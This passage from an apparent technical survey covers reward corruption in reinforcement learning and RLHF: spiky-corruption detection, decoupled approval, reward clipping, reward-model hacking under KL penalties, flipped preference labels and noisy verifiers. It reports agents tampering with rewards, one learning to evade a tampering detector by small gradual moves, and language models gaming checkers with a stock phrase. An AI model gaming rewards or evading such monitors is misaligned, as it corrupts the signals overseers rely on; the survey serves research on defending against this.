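The detection algorithm flags states in descending order of total violation until no two unflagged states break the rule. If the corruption is spiky, it never flags an uncorrupted state, because all the corrupt states come first and no violations remain without them. In the row of five, it flags only the second state.

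The learner then replaces each flagged reward with a lower bound that it computes from the unflagged states:

L(s) = max over unflagged s′ of (R̂(s′) − d(s, s′)).

The second state's left neighbour gives a lower bound of 4 − 1 = 3, and its right neighbour gives 5 − 1 = 4. The other two neighbours give smaller lower bounds, so the learner uses 4 instead of 11. The same neighbours give an upper bound of 5, which happens to be the true reward. But using upper bounds could make a corrupt state look better than it is and attract the learner again.

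Once the learner has flagged every corrupt state, using lower bounds keeps it from overestimating any policy, because it uses the true rewards of honest states and values corrupt states at no more than their true rewards. If some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, the learner estimates that policy's value correctly, so the policy with the highest estimate must also be optimal. Mancuso and colleagues' strongest result requires that such a policy exists. If every optimal policy visits a corrupt state, the learner may undervalue that state, but by at most twice the distance to the nearest honest state.

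A second algorithm combines this check with an ordinary reinforcement learning method. It collects observed rewards as the learner acts, checks the states visited so far for corruption, and trains on the corrected rewards. Its early decisions can be unreliable. For example, when the learner has seen only two states and they conflict, their total violations are equal, so the algorithm can't determine which one is corrupt.

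### The two gridworlds

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In one grid, some corners show a reward of 11, but their true reward is 6. The highest true reward in the grid is 10. The reported returns are consistent with eight-step episodes. A learner that takes three steps along the edge and then spends five in a corner has an observed return of 3 × 6 + 5 × 11 = 73, but a true return of 8 × 6 = 48. The best policy goes diagonally across the grid to the goal and gets a return of 64.

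| Learner | True return in both grids |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO with corrupt rewards | 48 |
| PPO with detection and replacement | 64 (optimal) |

Compared with PPO trained on clean rewards, the method needed 1.81 times as many episodes in one grid and 2.08 times as many in the other.

The other grid, OnTheWay, also has two corrupt cells further inside. The paper's map gives them a true reward of 6, but a return of 64 is possible only if their true reward is 8 and the learner passes through them. If 8 is the intended value, this grid is a harder test because the optimal policy passes through corrupt states, though the learner still found that policy.

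Clipping would have failed in the grid with corrupt corners. With a known maximum true reward of 10, the learner would change the 11 to 10, which makes a corner as attractive as the goal. The corner is quicker to reach, so the path to it would have an observed return of 3 × 6 + 5 × 10 = 68, still more than the 64 for the path to the goal. If rewards were noisy, with σ = 1 and the other settings of the running example, the plausible range would extend to 15.39 and the learner wouldn't flag the 11. A lower bound from uncorrupted neighbours can't exceed the corner's true reward of 6, so it would value the path to the corner at no more than 48.

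### What the method needs

The designer must supply a distance that matches how quickly true rewards can change. If the distances in the row of five were twice as large, the learner would still flag the second state, but it would replace the 11 with 3 instead of 4. Distances that are too small cause worse errors, because states with correct rewards then conflict with each other. In many tasks no useful distance exists. For example, if a goal has a reward of 10 and the four cells leading to it have rewards of 0, with one unit between cells, the goal has the highest total violation, so the learner flags it and replaces its reward with −1.

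Work that uses smoothness to learn faster faces a similar problem. *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2020) assumes that the optimal values of actions change smoothly, but allows a fixed error of up to ε in each. This adds regret of at most order HKε over K episodes of H steps. The spiky check could similarly permit differences of up to d(s, s′) + 2ε. It would then accept true rewards that are only roughly smooth, but it would miss small false ones and still flag the goal with a reward of 10.

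Most of a state's neighbours must also have correct rewards. Suppose the first three states in the row give a false reward of 11 and the last two give a correct reward of 4. The two uncorrupted states have total violations of 15 and 12, while the highest total among the corrupt states is 11. The learner therefore flags both uncorrupted states and keeps all three false rewards. A sensor that fails throughout a room could have this effect.

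False rewards that rise gradually can escape detection too. If a sensor's error grows slowly as the robot approaches a heater, neighbouring readings may never differ by more than the distance between them allows. The height of the false peak is then limited only by the size of the room. Even when corruption is spiky, a corrupt state may stay unflagged if it conflicts only with other corrupt states that the learner has already removed. Its reward must then be consistent with the reward of every honest state, so its error is at most twice the distance to the nearest honest state.

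If the errors are small and fixed, the learner may not need to find the corrupt states. When every observed reward is within ε of the true one, the state with the highest observed reward is at most 2ε worse than the best state. Liu and colleagues study errors whose allowed size is proportional to how much worse an action is than the best one, so the total error shrinks along with the learner's regret. They convert algorithms that tolerate corruption into algorithms that tolerate these errors, and extend the result to episodic decision processes. Everitt and colleagues reject the assumption of small errors for their examples, where corrupt states have high observed rewards and little or no true reward. The shower in one of these examples is dangerous because its error is larger than the difference between good and bad states.

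### Later work on tampering

The two grids still seem to be the main evidence for spiky detection. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also connects false rewards with a lack of smoothness, but it doesn't test spiky detection, look for corrupt states or replace their rewards. Its theory assumes a smooth proxy reward and bounds how sharply that reward can change around the policy's average action.

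Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the idea of decoupled feedback. In their model, the feedback is a supervisor's approval of an action, which takes the action's long-term consequences into account. Each state adds a fixed offset to the feedback the learner receives there. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks for feedback on the other, and updates its policy using only that feedback.

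Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the feedback. An ordinary learner receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. If a decoupled learner presses the button half the time, the offset adds an average of 5 to the feedback on both actions. It receives an average of 6 for working and 5 for pressing, so the difference is still 1, as it should be. This works even if the size of the offset and the states that have one are unknown, though a large offset makes individual updates noisier.

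The experiments on decoupled approval use a simulated 3D world from *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). The distance between blocks in this world represents the feedback, so an agent can change its reward by pushing a block. In an apple-collecting task, an ordinary agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average true return of 1.0. An agent trained with the policy gradient version of decoupled approval tampered in 6% and earned 13.7. An agent that received its true rewards directly, and so had nothing to gain from tampering, also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and earned 14.8. These results are averages over only two training runs per method.

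Uesato and colleagues also tried detection. They trained a neural network to recognise tampering, lowered the agent's reward when the network rated tampering likely, and ended the episode when it rated tampering very likely. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent trained without it. But an agent trained with the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without ending the episode. Uesato and colleagues name the spiky corruption paper among the approaches that identify false feedback, and warn that such approaches leave an incentive to tamper if the detector has any loophole. An agent that can choose its own false rewards could get past a smoothness check by spreading them gradually over neighbouring states.

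Decoupled approval requires that the offset not depend on which action the learner asks about. If tampering replaces all feedback with a constant, the feedback carries no information. In these experiments, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards. For the guarantee to hold with a human supervisor, that person would have to be able to judge the long-term consequences of each action.

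## Clipping and bounding rewards in deep reinforcement learning and language model training

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table or linear model with a neural network. Engineers have clipped rewards in these systems for over a decade, usually to keep training stable. The proofs about false rewards only partly apply here, because these systems often violate the assumptions behind the plausible range.

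### Reward clipping in Atari agents

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih and colleagues applied one algorithm with the same settings to 49 Atari games. Some games award one point at a time and others hundreds, so a learning rate that works for one game can fail in another. The researchers therefore clipped every reward to [−1, 1] to equalise the scales, not because the scores were corrupted. They acknowledged that clipping prevented the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

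The reduction to bounded corruption requires that clean rewards almost never fall outside the clipping range, but in many Atari games they routinely do. Suppose one action always earns 1 point, and another earns 10 points in a fifth of attempts and 0 otherwise. The second action is better, with a true mean of 2 compared with 1 for the first. Clipping rewards at 1 lowers the second action's mean to 0.2 and leaves the first's at 1, so the agent learns to prefer the first.

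Later methods rescaled the learning targets instead. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) introduced Pop-Art, which divides the targets by a running estimate of their spread. Whenever that estimate changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions in points stay the same. Both actions in the example are then on the same scale, and the second still looks twice as good. But rescaling doesn't protect against false rewards. One reward of 1,000,000 among 10,000 small ones raises the standard deviation to about 10,000, which shrinks a real difference of 1 point to 0.0001.

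Enforcing limits on rewards helps against tampering. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) found in *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that earlier poisoning attacks that rely on extreme rewards largely fail under such limits.

### Why reward-model error isn't random noise

Many language models learn from a predicted reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called the reward model learns to give higher scores to the responses they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly. We can write each score as the response's true quality plus an error, which resembles the earlier sum of a mean reward and noise.

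A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so its error never averages out, unlike the noise in a bandit, which is drawn afresh on each pull of an arm. This makes the error resemble the faults in corrupt reward MDPs.

Training also makes errors that inflate scores matter more. Suppose 10,000 responses all have a quality of 0.5, and their scores contain independent normal errors with σ = 1. The errors average about zero, but the highest score is about 4.35, of which about 3.85 is error. A range check would not flag it, because it is well inside the plausible range of [−5.39, 6.39]. The tail bound is correct for a response drawn at random, but training makes the model produce high-scoring responses much more often than random drawing would.

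Selecting high scores can still work if quality also varies. If quality and error are independent and both normal with a standard deviation of 1, a response that scores 6 above the mean has a true quality 3 above the mean on average. Selection can fail when errors and quality are linked. If padding an answer with extra text lowers its quality by 1 but raises its score by 2, a fully trained model will pad every answer, even though the error is small and bounded.

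### Heavy-tailed error under a KL penalty

The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original language model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero if they are identical and grows as P puts more probability on outcomes that are rare under Q. With π₀ for the original model and π for the trained one, training maximises

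E_π[score] − β·D(π‖π₀).

At the optimum, the probability of a response y is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(score(y)/β). Overrating a response by 1 therefore multiplies its probability, relative to correctly scored responses, by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows more generally that the loss from an imperfect reward model grows as the model's error increases and as the penalty weakens. It also proves that combining several reward models reduces the problem.

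Even a strong KL penalty can fail if the errors have heavy tails, meaning tails that shrink more slowly than any exponential function. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the original model's score exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. A new policy produces scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses instead of one in a million. This raises the average score by about 20 with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Another policy produces scores above 1,000,000 in one response out of 100,000, which gives the same increase with a divergence of 0.00015. If these high scores come from errors, the responses may be no better than before. If the scores were normally distributed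 with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 could raise the average by at most 0.4, and an increase of 20 would require a divergence of at least 200.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. But they think the independence assumption fails in practice, as it does in the padding example.

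They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text also found little to exploit. If a policy gave the best text from that search as 1% of its responses, its KL divergence would be 13.35, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the tests didn't measure independence.

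A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure if, as with the earlier clipping rule, the bound applies to each score before averaging. If training instead applies a bounded function to the average score, a policy with rare, enormous scores can reach the limit with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues conclude that near-optimal policies would then gain almost nothing in quality.

### Bounded scores in practice

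Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of limiting scores. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares a response's score r with the score r_ref of a response to the same prompt from the model before reinforcement learning:

reward = 1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))).

In the standard model of preferences, this is the predicted probability that a person prefers the new response. A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 4 higher gets 0.982, and one that scores 10 higher gets 0.99995. Once a response is 4 above the reference, raising its score further adds little reward. With the paper's penalty of β = 0.005, the optimal policy would make a response that is 10 above the reference about 36 times as likely as one that is 4 above, relative to their original probabilities. With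 raw scores, that factor would have more than 500 digits. Real training stops long before it reaches the optimum, but the two factors illustrate how much the incentive weakens.

The main experiment trained Gemma2-2B, a small open language model, with the PPO algorithm on about 33,000 examples. Another language model judged the trained model's responses against those from before reinforcement learning, with a correction for length. The table gives the win rate on one benchmark, where 50% means no change, and the score on a second, where the model scored 4.56 before reinforcement learning.

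| Reward used in training | Win rate | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score divided by its running standard deviation, after subtracting the mean | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Score rescaled to [0,1] by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping failed even though, in the same study, a fixed ceiling on the score reduced the damage and a lower ceiling reduced it further. Clipping probably failed because its interval moved. As the language model learned to exploit errors, the average score rose, which raised the cut-offs. The trimmed mean also estimates its cut-offs from data, but its guarantee requires the share of false rewards to stay below a fixed limit. A model that is learning to exploit errors keeps increasing the share of false rewards.

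PAR helps partly by keeping training numerically stable, as in the Atari agents. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large scores make its predictions unstable. Fu and colleagues found that PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt. With PPO, two other models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, collapsed when trained on raw scores but not with PAR, while Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either.

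PAR hardly raised the best performance reached during a run. Its main advantage was that performance stayed high for longer, so it mattered less exactly when training stopped. PAR also preserves the ranking of responses to the same prompt when they are scored against the same reference, so a response that scores high because of an error still ranks above a correctly scored response with a lower score.

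Bounding can also change which policy is best, as in the Atari example. Suppose one policy always scores 2 above the reference, and another scores 10 above it half the time and equal to it the other half. The second has the higher average, 5 compared with 2, but PAR gives the first an average reward of 0.88 and the second 0.75. This is a mistake if an advantage of 10 really is worth five times as much as an advantage of 2, but there is little reason to think so when the reward model was trained on comparisons.

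A one-sided limit is enough if scores can be extreme in only one direction. *LongR* (2026) trains a language model to reason over long texts with a reward that can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Clipping it at −1 raised the overall benchmark score from 36.23 to 36.98, with small gains in all five subsets. The reward was already usable without clipping, so this is weak evidence about how well clipping handles corrupted rewards.

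### Flagging outlying responses

If a false score can look normal, the response itself may still give it away. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, check the reward model's internal representation of a response, a list of numbers from which it computes the score. They train this reward model, InfoRM, to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. They then measure how far a representation s lies from those of responses written before reinforcement learning:

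D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier representations. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where ordinary responses vary little. If the ordinary representations follow a normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, and the test flags any response whose distance would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

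The experiments covered four language models and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploiting the reward model, for example because they were repetitive, off-topic or overly cautious, lay much further out than the others. When Miao and colleagues trained on an ordinary reward model's scores, the share of flagged responses was low at first and then rose sharply, so it could serve as a signal to stop training. Detection depended on the representation used, since outliers in the ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably match the exploiting responses.

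This test has a much higher false-alarm rate than the plausible range. It flags about 100 of every 10,000 ordinary responses, and possibly more, because the method removes some outlying responses before it estimates the covariance. A single flag is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and it is more useful to check whether the share of flags rises well above 1%. A new kind of response could also lie far from the old ones because it is better.

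Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the distance D from the score during training. On a test of harmlessness with Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with an ordinary reward model in 65.8% of comparisons and preferred the other model in 6.4%. Against a model trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, the new model won 42.8% of comparisons and lost 16.1%. Few of its responses were outliers, but this is limited evidence that it exploited the reward model less, because training had penalised outliers directly. Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to tamper in ways that their detector missed, and a language model might similarly learn to exploit the reward model's errors with responses close to ordinary ones. The win rates are better evidence, though GPT-4 both judged the comparisons and labelled the exploiting responses.

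### Flipped preference labels

Many signals in language model training have only two values. For example, a preference label records which of two responses a person preferred, and a flipped label is still a valid value. Clipping has no effect on flipped labels because any interval that excludes them also excludes honest labels. The corruption of each label is already bounded, so the total corruption C is the number of flips.

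Randomly flipping fewer than half of the preference labels weakens the signal without reversing it. If people prefer response A to B 95% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped at random, the data favour A only 68% of the time. A reward model trained on enough such data would score A 0.75 higher than B, instead of 2.94 higher. An adversary that chooses which labels to flip can reverse the preference in one kind of comparison by concentrating its flips there.

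Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, bound the damage from chosen flips. In each of K episodes, the learner gets one label comparing its behaviour with a fixed reference. An adversary sees the honest label and may flip it, up to C times in total, and the learner knows this limit. As in He and colleagues' method for linear bandits, observations about which the model is uncertain get less weight. If the environment's dynamics are known, regret is of order

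(d/κ)·√(K/a) + dC/(κa),

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features in a linear reward, and a is the share of worst outcomes that the learner cares about, so a = 1 means the ordinary average. κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into preference probabilities.

The regret caused by corruption grows linearly with C, the number of flipped labels, but each flip can add far more than 1 to the regret. For the usual S-shaped curve that converts score differences into preference probabilities, the minimum slope κ is at most 0.25. If scores can differ by 3, κ is about 0.045, which multiplies the regret from corruption by 22. For a learner that optimizes only for the worst tenth of outcomes, regret from corruption increases by another factor of 10, compared with 3.2 for regret from ordinary noise. In simulations of four attacks, the method consistently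 had lower regret with weighted labels than without weights.

With a fixed dataset, the guarantee depends on what the data cover. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study several interacting agents when an adversary can arbitrarily alter a share ε of the comparisons. If the uncorrupted data cover every direction of the feature space well, the final error from corruption is nearly proportional to ε. If they cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent can deviate from it, the bound weakens to order √ε. At ε = 1%, that is 0.1 instead of about 0.01, before constants. The methods that achieve these two bounds need too much computation to be practical, but a third method reaches order √ε with less computation by finding a weaker kind of equilibrium.

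Experiments with language models mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) randomly flipped labels among 19,852 comparisons and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the original labels was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. *CompassDPO* (2026) used safety data, and every method it tested got worse as the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 30%, but some declined much more slowly than others.

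These methods have no range to check, so they look for labels that conflict with what the model has learned from the rest of the data. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each pair's label is wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, the estimate averaged 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such an estimate is far weaker evidence of corruption than a reward of 1,000,000 when uncorrupted rewards stay below 7.

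The reliability-weighted method gives suspected labels less weight instead of reversing them. At most half of the labels it flagged had really been flipped, so reversing them all would have spoiled at least as many correct labels as it repaired. Its average win rate against DPO on the original labels was 54.1%, about the same as PLC-DPO's 54.0%. Both methods beat ordinary DPO even when nobody had flipped any labels, perhaps because the original labels also contain mistakes. In the PLC-DPO study, 22.9% of the supposedly clean labels conflicted with an independent reward model's scores.

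To defend against an adversary who flips preference labels, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing or down-weighting the K pairs whose flips would affect training most. This doesn't require knowing which labels are false, but it also removes or down-weights any correctly labeled pairs among the K.

### Automatic checkers

For mathematics and programming, training often uses a program that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model its errors with two rates. The checker passes a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and fails a correct one with probability ρ₁. If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average observed reward is

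(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)·R + ρ₀.

With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Correct answers still earn more, but the difference has shrunk from 1 to 0.7.

If both rates are known, the learner can undo the shift by replacing the observed reward y with

(y − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

In the example, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14, so that correct answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0. Clipping these values to [0,1] would turn them back into 1 and 0 and cancel the correction. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group of responses, which would also cancel the correction if it were applied first. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after standardisation.

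A second correction needs only ρ₁. It weights the update for a passed answer by ρ₁ and the update for a failed one by ρ₁ − 1. In this example, those weights are 0.2 and −0.8. They average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average training moves in the right direction. This version was more stable under heavy noise because it doesn't divide by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁, which can be small.

To estimate ρ₁, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of failed answers. Suppose 50 of 100 answers fail and the model finds that 4 of 10 sampled failures are correct. Then about 20 of the failed answers are correct. If all 50 passes are also correct, about 20 of 70 correct answers failed, so ρ₁ is about 29%. In tests on four models and six sets of mathematics problems, using this estimate with the second correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 percentage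 points over the uncorrected rule-based checker. Using the small language model as the only checker gave worse results than the rule-based checker for all four models, and it reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 12.6% before training to 8.7%.

In another experiment, the errors depended on the format of an answer, with a false-fail rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. The same solution to the same problem always got the same verdict. Training without correction reduced average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The corrections can therefore work even when the error rate is not constant.

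False passes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Cai and colleagues cite findings that language models used as checkers passed 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase about solving the problem step by step. Suppose a model solves half its problems, and the checker passes 10% of ordinary wrong answers (ρ₀ = 0.1) and fails 20% of ordinary correct ones (ρ₁ = 0.2). Genuine attempts then receive an average reward of 0.45, while wrong answers with the phrase average up to 0.668, so training favours the phrase. Correcting the rewards with the ordinary error rates widens the gap, because the averages become 0.5 for genuine attempts and up to 0.81 for wrong answers with the phrase. Cai and colleagues' second opinions miss these false passes because they recheck only failures, and a range check misses them because a false pass has the same value, 1, as a genuine one.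 Finding them would require rechecking answers that passed.
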